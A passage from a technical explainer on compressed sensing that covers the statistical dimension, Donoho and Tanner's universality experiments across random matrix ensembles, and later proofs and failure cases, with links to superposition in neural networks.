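The second proof concerns a single vector x and its descent cone, the set of directions z in which a small enough step from x does not increase the sum of absolute values. These are the directions for which the rate formula in the previous section gives zero or less. ℓ1 minimisation fails exactly when this cone and the null space of A, the set of all z with Az = 0, share a nonzero vector. With the colour matrix, they share one when x is a mix of red and green, but not when x is red minus green.

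If A is Gaussian, its null space is a uniformly random subspace of dimension N − m. Suppose the descent cone were also a subspace, of dimension d. Two subspaces in general position share a line exactly when their dimensions add up to more than N. In three-dimensional space, two planes through the origin share a line, but a plane and a line through the origin usually meet only there. Recovery would then fail whenever d > m and succeed otherwise, with no transition zone.

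A descent cone is not a subspace, but in high dimensions it behaves almost like one. Its effective dimension is the statistical dimension, which Amelunxen and colleagues define for any convex cone K as

$$d(K)=\mathbb E\,\|\Pi_K(h)\|^2$$

where h is a vector of N independent standard Gaussian numbers and Π_K(h) is the point of K nearest to h. For a subspace this is the ordinary dimension. For the cone of nonnegative vectors, the nearest point keeps the positive entries of h and replaces the others by zero, which preserves half of the squared length on average, so d(K) = N/2. A round cone whose sides make an angle of 30° with its axis has a statistical dimension of about 32.5 in 128 dimensions.

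Their theorem on recovery is that, for any fixed x and any failure tolerance η between 0 and 1,

$$m\le d(K)-a_\eta\sqrt N\;\Rightarrow\;\text{success probability}\le\eta$$
$$m\ge d(K)+a_\eta\sqrt N\;\Rightarrow\;\text{success probability}\ge1-\eta$$

where K is the descent cone at x and a_η = √(8 ln(4/η)). Unlike the face-counting theorem, it holds at every finite N, and it proves failure on one side as firmly as success on the other. One way to read it is that minimising the sum contributes the equivalent of N − d(K) extra equations. Recovery needs these and the m measurements to add up to at least N.

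### Why a cone acts like a subspace

When h is projected onto a cone with flat sides, the nearest point lies on a face whose dimension ℓ is random because it depends on h. The probabilities v_ℓ of the possible dimensions are the cone's intrinsic volumes. For the cone of nonnegative vectors, ℓ is the number of positive entries of h, so it is distributed exactly like the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. With N = 10,000, it has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50.

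A classical result, the Crofton formula, gives the probability that a random null space meets a cone that is not itself a subspace:

$$2\,(v_{m+1}+v_{m+3}+v_{m+5}+\cdots)$$

The intrinsic volumes with even ℓ and those with odd ℓ each add up to 1/2. Twice the sum of every other term is therefore close to the sum of all the terms, so the failure rate is close to the probability that ℓ exceeds m.

This also connects the two proofs. The faces of the descent cone at x correspond to the faces G of the cross-polytope that contain F, the face on which x lies. The nearest point to h lies on the face for G with probability β(F, G)·α(G, C). Each v_ℓ is therefore a sum of products of internal and external angles, and summing the Crofton formula over all F gives the formula for lost faces. Donoho and Tanner estimate the terms one by one, whereas Amelunxen and colleagues need only the mean of ℓ, which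 equals the statistical dimension, and a proof that ℓ is rarely far from it.

That proof works for every convex cone. If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction, the squared length of its projection onto an ℓ-dimensional subspace is close to ℓ/N, and that of its projection onto K is close to d(K)/N. Both hold because any function that changes slowly from point to point on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant.

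The probability that the squared length of the projection onto K exceeds s drops steeply from 1 to 0 as s increases past d(K)/N. Another classical result, the spherical Steiner formula, expresses this probability as an average of the corresponding probabilities for subspaces of each dimension ℓ, with weights v_ℓ. Each of those probabilities also drops steeply, but near ℓ/N. If the weight were spread over widely different dimensions, the average would fall gradually. Because it falls steeply, nearly all the weight must be on dimensions close to d(K). *From Steiner Formulas for Cones to Concentration of Intrinsic Volumes* (2013) develops this approach further and obtains a nearly optimal bound on how far the weight spreads around d(K).

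### The same curve from the cone

The statistical dimension for ℓ1 minimisation equals the expected squared distance from h to the cone of outward normals, the vectors at least 90° from every direction in the descent cone. An outward normal has the entry τ·sign(x_i) wherever x_i is nonzero and entries between −τ and τ elsewhere, for some τ ≥ 0.

For a given τ, each of the k nonzero positions contributes 1 + τ² to the expected squared distance. Each other position contributes only if h_i lies outside the range from −τ to τ, and on average this comes to 2g(τ), where g is the function from the previous section. Choosing the best τ gives

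$$d(K)\approx\min_{\tau\ge0}\Bigl[k(1+\tau^2)+(N-k)\,2g(\tau)\Bigr]$$

Dividing by N and setting d(K) = m gives the boundary that the previous section derived from approximate message passing. The two derivations agree because both measure how well soft thresholding can remove Gaussian noise from a sparse vector. For nonnegative vectors, the outward normals may have arbitrarily negative entries wherever x is zero. Only values of h_i above τ then contribute, so 2g(τ) becomes g(τ), which gives the higher curve.

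The formula slightly overestimates d(K) because it fixes one τ in advance, while the closest outward normal may have a different τ for each h. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the excess is at most 2√(N/k). For N = 1,000 and k = 193, where d(K) is about 500, this bound is less than 5 measurements.

The guaranteed transition zone is much wider than the real one. In the same example, the theorem guarantees 99% success only with about 719 or more measurements, and 99% failure only with about 281 or fewer. Donoho and Tanner's measured widths suggest that the success rate actually rises from 1% to 99% over about 75 measurements. The theorem's width scales correctly with N, but its constant is too large.

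For very sparse vectors, a more useful version of the theorem replaces √N with a width that depends on the smaller of d(K) and N − d(K). In the earlier example, with N = 10,000 and k = 50, d(K) is about 354. The simple version needs a margin of 692 measurements, which exceeds d(K), so it cannot establish failure for any m. The refined version guarantees 99% success from about 511 measurements and 99% failure up to about 197. It also explains why the transition zone, measured in m, narrows towards both ends of the diagram.

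The argument does not depend on sparsity and applies to any convex function that one might minimise in place of the sum of absolute values. One of the paper's examples is a vector whose entries are all different and known, but in an unknown order. For the convex method studied there, the statistical dimension is N − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is 94.8 for N = 100. In the paper's experiment, the success rate passed 50% at 95.2 measurements. The transition is sharp here too, but the method is nearly useless, because it needs only about five fewer measurements than the 100 that determine the vector without any knowledge of its entries.

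Both proofs use only one property of Gaussian matrices, which is that the null space of A is equally likely to point in any direction. A matrix of random zeros and ones lacks this property at any finite size, as does a random selection of Fourier measurements. So neither proof explains why the boundary appears in the same place in experiments with such matrices.

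## How was the claim of universality tested?

By 2009, the Donoho–Tanner curve had appeared in simulations with no obvious connection to Gaussian matrices. One simulation tested stepwise regression, which builds a formula by adding one explanatory variable at a time. With 200 candidate variables, the error rose abruptly, roughly along the signed curve. In another, Donoho and Tanner fitted a linear model to data with a few very wrong values by minimising the sum of the absolute errors. The fit failed when the number of wrong values passed a limit that the same curve predicts.

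The second case is equivalent to sparse recovery. If there are N observations and the model has N − m coefficients, then m combinations of the observations cancel the model's contribution, whatever its coefficients are, and leave m measurements of the vector of errors. That vector is sparse, and the fitting method is ℓ1 minimisation. With 1,000 observations and 500 coefficients, the fit should tolerate about 193 wrong values. But that number comes from a theory that assumes Gaussian measurements, and the simulation used a fixed pattern of 1s and −1s.

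Results like these led Donoho and Tanner to their universality hypothesis. For a random sparse vector x and a matrix A drawn from a "well-behaved" distribution, the success rates of ℓ1 minimisation, with or without the nonnegativity constraint, should match those proved for large Gaussian matrices. This combines two claims, that other ensembles behave like the Gaussian one and that problems of moderate size behave like the limit. "Well-behaved" is not defined here, but it has to exclude some distributions, such as one that makes every entry of A equal to 1, because all m measurements would then be the same number.

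### The ensembles

Donoho and Tanner tested eight non-Gaussian ensembles:

| Ensemble | How to draw the matrix |
|---|---|
| Bernoulli | each entry 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Rademacher | each entry 1 or −1, equally likely |
| Ternary (1/3) | each entry −1, 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Ternary (2/5) | the same values, but 3/5 of entries are 0 on average |
| Ternary (1/10) | the same values, but 9/10 of entries are 0 on average |
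| Fourier | m random rows of the N × N discrete cosine transform, whose rows are waves of different frequencies |
| Hadamard | m random rows of an N × N matrix of 1s and −1s with orthogonal rows |
| Expander | all columns different, each with 1/15 of its entries 1 and the rest 0 |

They tested each ensemble with nonnegative vectors, whose nonzero entries were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and with signed vectors, whose nonzero entries were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They used N = 200, 400 and 1,600, except for the Hadamard matrices, which had N = 256 and 512. For each N and m, they chose values of k that took the success rate from 95% down to 5%. Success again meant six correct digits.

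The paper puts the total at 2,948,000 optimisations in 16,984 situations, where a situation is one choice of ensemble, sign rule, N, m and k. The work took 6.8 years of processor time, or a little over a minute per problem, spread over as many as 200 processors. (The two totals don't quite fit together. At 200 trials per situation, 2,948,000 optimisations cover 14,740 situations, which is exactly the number in the paper's main regressions. The larger count probably includes two ensembles whose results arrived later.)

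### Comparing success rates

The lines of 50% success for all the ensembles nearly coincide with the two theoretical curves on a plot. In *Precise Undersampling Theorems*, Donoho and Tanner report that at N = 1,600 the values of ρ on these lines are within 0.02 of the theoretical values. With 640 measurements, 0.02 is about 13 nonzero entries, so real differences could be too small to see on a plot.

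The formal test compares success rates directly. For every situation, Donoho and Tanner ran 200 trials with the non-Gaussian ensemble and 1,000 with Gaussian matrices of the same shape. If the success rates are s₁ and s₀ respectively, the Z-score is

$$Z=\frac{s_0-s_1}{\text{standard error of }(s_0-s_1)}$$

A positive Z means recovery worked more often with Gaussian matrices. With rates of 50% and 44%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points and Z is about 1.6. If the true rates are equal, about 95% of Z-scores should lie between −2 and 2.

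This test can detect small shifts in the boundary. At N = 1,600 and m = 640, the boundary for signed vectors is at about 215 nonzero entries. Based on the measured width of the transition zone, moving the boundary by two entries would change the success rate there by about 8 percentage points, enough for a Z-score of 2. Averaging hundreds of Z-scores can reveal a consistent shift of a fraction of an entry.

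Donoho and Tanner also tried the method on cases with known answers. First they compared Gaussian matrices with another set of Gaussian matrices. For nonnegative vectors, 170 of 180 Z-scores were between −2 and 2, and for signed vectors 175 of 181 were, as expected if nothing differs. Then they compared success rates for nonnegative vectors with those for signed ones, which have different boundaries. The Z-scores were far from zero, some of them near −30. This second check is easy to pass because the two boundaries are far apart, so the calculation above is better evidence of the method's sensitivity to small differences.

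The experiment tested two hypotheses. The strong null hypothesis is that the Z-scores follow a standard normal distribution at every size, so that success rates exactly match those with Gaussian matrices. The weak null hypothesis allows differences that vanish as N grows. Donoho and Tanner expected the strong version to fail, by analogy with the central limit theorem. Sums of many independent random numbers approach a normal distribution, but at any finite size they deviate from it slightly, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for symmetric distributions and 1/√N for asymmetric ones.

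### Close agreement, but not exact

The great majority of Z-scores were between −2 and 2, so most individual comparisons gave no sign of a difference from the Gaussian ensemble.

The second finding is that the success rates are nevertheless not identical. When Donoho and Tanner plotted the Z-scores against δ, the points tilted. They fitted the 9,996 Z-scores from the Bernoulli, Fourier, Ternary (1/3) and Ternary (2/5) ensembles with the formula

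$$\text{average }Z=\frac{a+b\,(\delta-\tfrac12)}{\sqrt N}$$

with separate numbers a and b for each ensemble and sign rule. The tilts were far too consistent to be chance. For Fourier matrices and nonnegative vectors, the published coefficients give a ≈ 1.6 and b ≈ 71. At N = 200, the average Z then runs from −1.9 at δ = 0.1 to 2.1 at δ = 0.9, so Fourier matrices do slightly better than Gaussian ones with few measurements and slightly worse with many. At N = 1,600, the range is only −0.7 to 0.7. Once the fitted averages are subtracted, the remaining scatter has a standard deviation of 1.04, close to the value of 1 for pure sampling noise.

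The third finding is that the data do not contradict the weak hypothesis. Donoho and Tanner added 16 parameters to the formula, for terms that stay constant as N grows. This reduced the sum of squared errors only from 10,843 to 10,830, slightly less than expected from fitting noise. The rate of decay is less certain. Among the powers of N they tried, N^(−1/2) fitted best, accounting for about 98% of the variation in the fitted tilts. But N^(−1/4) accounted for about 95%, and three sizes are few for telling such powers apart.

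This uncertainty matters little for the location of the boundary. If some ensemble's boundary were 0.005 lower in ρ at every N, the resulting difference in success rates would grow with N, because the transition zone narrows. Near the boundary, Z would be about 1 at N = 200 and about 3 at N = 1,600. The measured averages instead shrank as N grew. Even if they had levelled off, the boundaries would still converge, because a fixed difference in success rates corresponds to a smaller displacement as the zone narrows. If the averages do fall as N^(−1/2), the displacement in ρ falls as 1/N, which is a roughly constant number of nonzero entries. In the Fourier example, this is only one or two entries at either size, assuming the zone is about as wide as for signed vectors.

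### Why very sparse matrices fail at small sizes

Donoho and Tanner left the Ternary (1/10) and expander ensembles out of that fit because their results looked different. With few measurements at N = 200, some Z-scores were as high as 20.

These matrices cause problems because they consist mostly of zeros. In a Ternary (1/10) matrix with 20 rows, each column has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of being entirely zero. With N = 200, about 24 columns are zero on average, and no method can recover the corresponding entries of x. Small groups of nonzero columns can also cancel one another. In expander matrices with N = 200 and m up to 40, Donoho and Tanner found combinations of only six columns that add up to zero. In the geometric picture, such dependencies destroy faces of the polytope that would survive a Gaussian projection. Gaussian matrices almost never have these dependencies, because any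 m of their columns are independent.

The paper lists the number of nonzero entries at which the success rate was closest to 50%:

| N | m | Signed: Gaussian | Signed: Ternary (1/10) | Signed: expander | Nonnegative: Gaussian | Nonnegative: Ternary (1/10) | Nonnegative: expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 200 | 60 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
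| 1,600 | 160 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 39 | 38 | 40 |

The first and last rows have the same δ, but the gap is large in the first and only one entry in the last. Zero columns explain much of the difference. When the matrix has 160 rows, the probability that a given column is zero falls to about 5 in 100 million, so only about one matrix in 13,000 has a zero column among its 1,600.

Even at N = 200, the damage is limited, because a dependency among a few columns usually involves positions where x is zero, and many such dependencies do no harm. Shifting the boundary down by about one transition width accounts for most of the discrepancy in the Ternary (1/10) results.

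Some of the discrepancy remained at the largest size. For signed vectors and Ternary (1/10) matrices, the average Z-score fell from about 11 at N = 200 and δ = 0.125 to about 3.5 at N = 1,600 and δ = 0.1. A Z-score of 3.5 is statistically clear, but at that size it means a shift of only about one nonzero entry. For δ of 0.4 or more, the average was already below 1. The formula for these ensembles also needed a bend at δ = 1/2, and still fitted less well than the one for the other four. A few of the constant terms were statistically significant, which Donoho and Tanner attribute to the imperfect formula. The case for agreement in the limit is therefore somewhat weaker for these two ensembles, and rests mainly on how much the differences shrank between N = 200 and N = 1,600.

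### Two ensembles held back

Choosing a formula and judging its fit on the same data can make the fit look better than it is. Donoho and Tanner could check for this partly by accident, because the Rademacher and Hadamard runs finished after they had completed the rest of the analysis. They applied the formulas they had already chosen to the new data and re-estimated only the coefficients.

The Rademacher ensemble behaved like the ordinary ones. At N = 200, its success rates were slightly higher than the Gaussian ones, and the difference shrank as N grew. Once the fitted averages were removed, 380 of the 394 Z-scores for nonnegative vectors at N = 1,600 lay between −2 and 2, compared with about 374 expected under a normal distribution. Constant terms again did not improve the fit, although the formula still required the bend at δ = 1/2.

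Hadamard matrices were an exception. At N = 256 and small m, some Z-scores exceeded 10, and a shift of one transition width again described the results reasonably well. Most of the discrepancy was gone at N = 512. These runs covered only two sizes, both fairly small, so they can't confirm how fast the discrepancy decays. For nonnegative vectors at N = 512, the Z-scores were also more spread out than sampling noise would explain. Donoho and Tanner suggest that the success rate varies from one Hadamard matrix to another while its average matches the Gaussian value.

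### How far the evidence reaches

These results make it unlikely that the tested ensembles have noticeably different boundaries over most of the diagram. They do not prove that the boundaries coincide in the limit, and they do not identify a mechanism that would predict the result for a new ensemble. The smallest δ tested at N = 1,600 was 0.1, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the extreme undersampling that makes superposition interesting.

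The eight ensembles are few and fairly similar. Some have dependent rows or columns, but Donoho and Tanner note that all have "a certain air of 'orthogonality' or 'weak independence'". The experiment did not test matrices that an optimiser has adapted to the data, as happens when a toy model is trained. Each trial used a newly drawn matrix, so the success rates describe whole ensembles, and an individual matrix could do better or worse.

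The universality tests also used a specific decoder, ℓ1 minimisation. Other recovery methods have sharp transitions too, but Maleki and Donoho found in their tests that the location of the transition varied between methods. Agreement across matrices under ℓ1 minimisation therefore does not imply that a ReLU readout has the same boundary.

### A fixed location and an open problem

Donoho and Tanner suggest that "rigidity" might be a better name for what they observed, since universal transitions in physics can differ in location. In percolation, a standard model in statistical physics, each link between neighbouring points on a very large grid opens at random with the same probability. An unbroken path across the grid appears once this probability passes a threshold, which is about 0.35 on a triangular grid, 0.5 on a square one and 0.65 on a honeycomb. Just above each threshold, the share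 of points in the giant connected cluster grows as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 5/36. Physicists call this power universal because it is the same on all three grids, even though the thresholds differ.

Donoho and Tanner posed the open problem of characterising the "universality class" of the Gaussian ensemble, meaning the set of ensembles that share its boundary. They noted that the corresponding question for the central limit theorem took two centuries to answer. There are now partial answers. *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (2022) defines such classes for a related regression problem with noise, and *Universality of first-order methods on random and deterministic matrices* (2026) extends the theory to deterministic Fourier-type matrices. But Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional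 Statistics*, still list going beyond Gaussian matrices among the main directions for future work.

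## For which matrices is universality proved, and where does it fail?

Two theorems now prove much of what the 2009 simulations suggested. If the entries of A are independent, with mean zero, equal variances and no extreme outliers, ℓ1 minimisation has the same boundary as it does for Gaussian matrices. For matrices with dependent entries, such as random rows of a Fourier transform, the evidence is still mostly experimental. Some matrices do much worse than Gaussian ones, and a few do better.

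### Following an algorithm instead of counting faces

Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012), in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*, gave the first proof for non-Gaussian matrices. The entries of A must be independent, with mean zero and the same variance, but they can have different distributions. They must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are about as rare as under some normal distribution, or rarer. Finally, each entry must contain an independent Gaussian part, which can be arbitrarily small but must not shrink as N grows. Under these assumptions, the success rate for signed vectors tends to 1 below the Donoho–Tanner curve and to 0 above it.

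The angle formulas require a uniformly random null space, so Bayati and colleagues instead analyze approximate message passing, which repeatedly takes a noisy reading of every entry of the signal and soft-thresholds it. If a polynomial replaces the soft threshold, each reading after a fixed number of rounds is a sum of products of entries of A. A product in which some entry of A appears only once averages to zero, because that entry has mean zero. Products in which an entry appears three or more times are too few to matter when N is large. In the remaining products, every entry appears exactly twice, so only the variance of the entries affects the result. The readings therefore behave as they would for a Gaussian matrix, and approximating the soft threshold by polynomials extends this result to the original algorithm.

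To derive a statement about faces from this, the proof treats the two sides of the curve separately. Above the curve, the algorithm settles on a wrong answer. For a suitable threshold, this answer almost fits the measurements, and its sum of absolute values is well below that of x. A small least-squares correction makes the fit exact and barely changes the sum. So x is not the minimiser, and its face ends up in the interior of the shadow.

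Below the curve, the proof requires a hyperplane that touches the shadow only at the face of x. Algebraically, some combination of the rows of A must equal the sign of x_i wherever x_i is nonzero and lie strictly between −1 and 1 elsewhere. Late in the algorithm's run, the amount that soft thresholding removes from each reading, divided by the threshold, is close to such a combination.

"Close" is good enough if the columns whose values are near ±1 are far from linearly dependent. The share of such columns is about k/N + 2(1 − k/N)Φ(−τ), which is less than m/N below the curve and equals m/N on it. But the algorithm selects these columns using A itself, so they could still be nearly dependent. The small Gaussian part rules this out. Bayati and colleagues regard it as an artefact of the proof, and they need it only to prove success below the curve. Requiring it excludes matrices of 1s and −1s,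 and every other matrix whose entries take finitely many values.

### Exchanging entries for Gaussian ones

*Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications* (Oymak and Tropp, 2015) removed the Gaussian part. It requires independent entries that are symmetric about zero and have variance 1, with a bound on the average of |a|^p for some p above 4, where a is an entry. These conditions allow entries of ±1, sparse matrices with a fixed share of nonzero entries, and Student t entries with five degrees of freedom, which produce outliers much more often than a normal distribution does.

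Their theorem concerns the statistical dimension d(K) of the descent cone K at x. Fix a tolerance ε and suppose that d(K) is at least some fixed fraction of N. Once N is large enough,

$$m\ge(1+\varepsilon)\,d(K)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{success probability}\ge 1-C_pN^{1-p/4}$$
$$m\le(1-\varepsilon)\,d(K)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{failure probability}\ge 1-C_pN^{1-p/4}$$

Since d(K) is the same as before, the boundary is also the same. The theorem applies to any closed convex cone, so it also gives the higher curve for nonnegative vectors.

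Oymak and Tropp study the smallest length of Az over all vectors z of length 1 in the descent cone. If this minimum is positive, the null space of A meets the cone only at zero and recovery succeeds. They compare the minimum for A with that for a Gaussian matrix by exchanging entries between the two matrices, a technique Lindeberg introduced to prove the central limit theorem.

Suppose that f is a smooth function of the matrix and we replace one entry a by a Gaussian number. As a function of that entry,

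$$f(a)=f(0)+f'(0)\,a+\tfrac12f''(0)\,a^2+\tfrac16f'''(0)\,a^3+\cdots$$

Before and after the exchange, a has average 0, a² has average 1, and, by symmetry, a³ has average 0. The average of f therefore changes only through the fourth-order terms. If these are small enough, all mN exchanges together change the average of f very little. The proof first replaces the cone with a finite set of directions and the minimum with a smooth approximation, because a minimum is not a smooth function.

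If z has a single nonzero entry, the length of Az depends on only one column, and exchanging that column's entries can change the length a lot. Any coordinate may be the large one for some z in the cone, so no column seems safe to exchange. Oymak and Tropp therefore divide the cone into pieces, one for each small set J of coordinates. Each piece contains the vectors whose entries outside J are small, and for that piece they exchange only the columns outside J. They show that the few columns they did not exchange have a negligible effect. For a Gaussian matrix, the minimum length of Az is about √m − √d(K), which is positive when m exceeds d(K).

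The proof of failure on the other side of the transition applies the same kind of exchange to the distance between the row space of A and the cone of outward normals. If that distance is positive, the null space of A must meet the descent cone.

### What an error of o(N) leaves out

The short form of the theorem places the boundary at d(K) with an error of o(N) measurements, which becomes negligible compared with N as N grows. This determines the limiting curve but gives little information about the error at a particular N. For example, N^0.9 is o(N), but it is about 4,000 at N = 10,000. In the running example with 10,000 features and 50 active ones, d(K) is only 354, so an error of that size would be about 11 times d(K).

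Oymak and Tropp leave open how wide the transition is for non-Gaussian matrices, though the simulations suggest the same √N scaling. They also leave open how small d(K) can be relative to N before universality breaks down. They say a refined argument would allow k to grow like N^(1−ε) for some small ε that depends on the tails of the entries. That still leaves out much of the very sparse regime where superposition is most useful.

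In the simulations, Ternary (1/10) matrices, in which nine-tenths of the entries are zero, still differed detectably from Gaussian ones at N = 1,600. Their entries are independent and symmetric, so the theorem applies after rescaling, and the difference in the location of the boundary must vanish in the limit. The theorem doesn't cover the expander matrices, because fixing the number of 1s in each column makes the entries dependent. Neither theorem covers the Bernoulli ensemble of 0s and 1s, because its entries have mean 1/2. But subtracting 1/2 from every entry gives a null space that shares all but at most one dimension with the original, so the observed agreement with Gaussian matrices is not surprising.

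### Matrices with little or no randomness

Random signs alone can sometimes produce exact universality. Take any N columns in m dimensions such that every m of them are independent, and flip the sign of each column at random. The probability that the null space contains no nonzero vector with all entries nonnegative is

$$2^{-(N-1)}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

whatever the columns were. The colour matrix has eight sign patterns. Only all-plus and all-minus leave a nonnegative vector in the null space, so the probability is 3/4. Oymak and Tropp trace the result to classical work by Schläfli and Wendel. It also explains one of their own experiments, in which matrices of ±1s with N = 64 matched the exact Gaussian probabilities. The cone there was the set of nonnegative vectors, for which the match has to be exact apart from rare coincidences among the columns.

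The descent cone in sparse recovery has no such exact formula, but random signs still help a great deal. In *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, Dudeja, Sen and Lu consider matrices A = JS, where J is fixed and S flips the signs of its columns at random. Such a matrix has only N random signs, compared with mN random numbers in a Gaussian matrix. They require the eigenvalues of JᵀJ to stay bounded and their distribution to converge as N grows. They also require JᵀJ and each of its powers to be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, with no entry off by more than about 1/√N.

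The last condition becomes simple if the rows of J are orthogonal and have length 1. JᵀJ then equals all its own powers, so it is enough that the columns have equal lengths and that no two have an inner product much larger than 1/√N. Equiangular tight frames meet this condition as well as any matrix can. These are matrices with orthogonal rows of equal length and equally long columns, in which every pair of columns has an inner product of the same size,

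$$\sqrt{\frac{m(N-m)}{N^2(N-1)}}\le\frac1{\sqrt N}$$

The colour matrix qualifies after multiplication by √(2/3), which makes its inner products −1/3, as the formula requires. An identity matrix placed next to a cosine transform also qualifies.

The theorem shows that proximal gradient descent behaves identically in the limit on two such matrices with the same eigenvalue distribution, for any fixed number of steps. This method alternates between reducing the squared error in the measurements and shrinking the entries of the estimate. The final estimates also agree if the penalty on the entries is strongly convex, for example because it includes a small multiple of the sum of their squares. Dudeja, Sen and Lu tested this with N = 2²¹, about two million entries, and a penalty with a squared term one thousandth the size of the absolute-value term. Matrices constructed in very different ways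 gave matching errors. But plain ℓ1 minimisation has no squared term, so the theorem does not establish its boundary when m < N.

*Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices* (2022) and *Universality of AMP via Tree Pairings* (2025) belong to the same line of work on how algorithms behave.

For ℓ1 minimisation itself, the main evidence about deterministic matrices comes from Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues (2013), in *Deterministic matrices matching the compressed sensing phase transitions of Gaussian random matrices*. In their experiments, A is fixed and only x is random. They found agreement with the Gaussian transition for several equiangular tight frames, mostly with complex entries, and for matrices that combine an identity matrix with a matrix of waves. These examples motivated *Spectral Universality*. Its random column signs add little restriction when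 the signs of x are already random, because flipping the sign of a column has the same effect as flipping the sign of an entry of x, which changes nothing on average. This argument fails for nonnegative vectors, because a flipped entry would be negative.

The evidence for ℓ1 minimisation now stands as follows:

| Matrix | Agreement with the Gaussian boundary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent symmetric entries, including ±1 and a fixed share of zeros | Proved | Oymak and Tropp |
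| Independent sub-Gaussian entries with a small Gaussian part, symmetric or not | Proved for signed vectors | Bayati and colleagues |
| Independent entries of 0 or 1 | Observed | Donoho and Tanner |
| Random rows of a Fourier or Hadamard matrix | Observed | Donoho and Tanner |
| Expander matrices | Observed at large sizes | Donoho and Tanner |
| Equiangular tight frames and similar fixed matrices | Observed; a related regression result is proved with random signs | Monajemi and colleagues; *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices* |

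### Matrices that miss the curve

Besides the all-ones matrix, matrices with very sparse columns can fail at any size. Ternary (1/10) matrices don't have this problem at large sizes, because their columns gain nonzero entries as m grows. The problem persists when the average number of nonzero entries per column is fixed. If the average is 3, about 5% of columns are zero at any size, and a vector with 100 nonzero entries has at least one that multiplies a zero column more than 99% of the time.

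Columns of unequal length also move the boundary. If column i is short, x_i has to be larger to have the same effect on the measurements, so ℓ1 minimisation penalises it more. If the red column of the colour matrix shrinks to a fraction s of its length, one unit of red gives the same measurements as −s of green and −s of blue, whose absolute values add up to 2s. When s is below 1/2, that sum is less than 1, so ℓ1 minimisation returns the wrong answer even though only one colour is present.

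The effect is milder in a large random matrix. For a Gaussian matrix with columns of unequal length, the statistical-dimension formula still works if we divide each τ by the length of its column. With N = 1,000 and 193 signed nonzero entries, recovery needs about 500 measurements when all columns have the same length. The number rises to about 541 if half the columns are twice as long as the rest, and to about 694 if they are ten times as long. Rescaling or mixing the rows has no such effect, because any invertible combination of exact measurements carries the same information.

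Strong correlations between columns can hurt recovery much more. Suppose the N = 2m columns form m pairs of opposite directions, with different pairs orthogonal. Training produced this arrangement in Elhage and colleagues' network for four features in two dimensions. Signed recovery is impossible, because 1 on a column and −1 on its opposite give the same measurements. Nonnegative recovery works as long as no pair has both members active. With N = 1,000 and m = 500, the chance of meeting this condition falls to one half at about 37 nonzero entries, compared with 279 for a Gaussian matrix. The limit grows like √N, so the corresponding ρ tends to zero as N grows.

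Universality can also fail when a matrix does not mix the vector's entries widely enough. In a block-diagonal matrix, each group of measurements involves only its own group of entries. *Phase transitions in deterministic compressed sensing, with application to magnetic resonance spectroscopy* (Monajemi, 2016) shows that certain undersampling schemes in spectroscopy have the same transitions as such matrices. Recovering the whole vector requires recovery to succeed in every block, and some blocks receive more than their share of nonzero entries. For a matrix with N = 1,600 and m = 640, divided into eight Gaussian blocks, the transition widths measured by Donoho and Tanner suggest that the 50% point falls from about 215 signed nonzero entries to roughly 160. This loss vanishes as N grows if the number of blocks is fixed, but it gets worse if the block size is fixed.

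### Matrices that beat the curve

For nonnegative vectors, Donoho and Tanner point to cyclic polytopes as an exception in the other direction. Give each entry of x its own number t_j, and let column j be (1, t_j, t_j², …, t_j^(m−1)). Suppose the nonzero entries of x are at positions in a set S, and consider the polynomial

$$q(t)=\prod_{i\in S}(t-t_i)^2$$

The polynomial q is zero at the positions in S and positive at all the others. If 2k ≤ m − 1, its degree is low enough for the measurements to determine the sum of q(t_j)x_j over all j. This sum is zero for the true x, so it must also be zero for any other nonnegative solution, which can then be nonzero only on S. Since the columns in S are independent, the nonnegative solution is unique.

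So 101 measurements recover every nonnegative vector with up to 50 nonzero entries, however large N is. At N = 1,000, a Gaussian matrix of that size recovers only typical vectors, with up to about 24 nonzero entries. But columns for neighbouring values of t are nearly parallel, so small measurement errors can cause large errors in the recovered vector. The toy model also has nonnegative features, so a learned matrix could in principle lie on either side of the transition curve.

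### Quantities that depend on the matrix

Oymak and Tropp show that the smallest length of Az over a suitable convex set is universal, but the largest length need not be. In their example, z ranges over the nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to 1, and the largest length of Az is always the length of A's longest column. If the entries of A are ±1, every column has length exactly √m, which is about 5.7 for m = 32. The longest of 64 Gaussian columns of the same size is typically longer than 7.

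Universality also depends on how length is measured. Oymak and Tropp replace the usual length of Az with the sum of its absolute values and find that even the minimum over a set can then depend on the matrix. In the simplest case, the set contains only the vector (1, 0, …, 0), so the sum is taken over the first column of A. It averages m for entries of ±1 and about 0.8m for Gaussian entries. Two matrices can therefore have the same boundary for exact recovery but differ in other respects, such as the largest signal they can produce.

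### Conditions to check on a given matrix

The theorems for independent entries describe how a matrix was drawn, so they do not apply to one that training has adjusted. The conditions on JᵀJ are more useful, because one can check them on a single matrix. For exact measurements only the row space matters, so the rows can first be made orthogonal. For a weight matrix W of rank m, this leads to

$$P=W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W$$

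which projects vectors onto the row space of W. The checks below combine the conditions from *Spectral Universality* with the failures above. No theorem yet guarantees that a matrix passing them has the Donoho–Tanner boundary under ℓ1 minimisation, but the deterministic matrices that matched it in experiments suggest that it should.

| Condition | What to check, with values for N = 1,000 and m = 500 | Example of a violation |
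|---|---|---|
| The measurements are independent | W has rank m; otherwise use its rank in place of m | All-ones matrix |
| Every entry has about the same weight | Diagonal entries of P are near m/N = 0.5, typically within 0.02 for a Gaussian matrix | Zero columns; columns of very unequal length |
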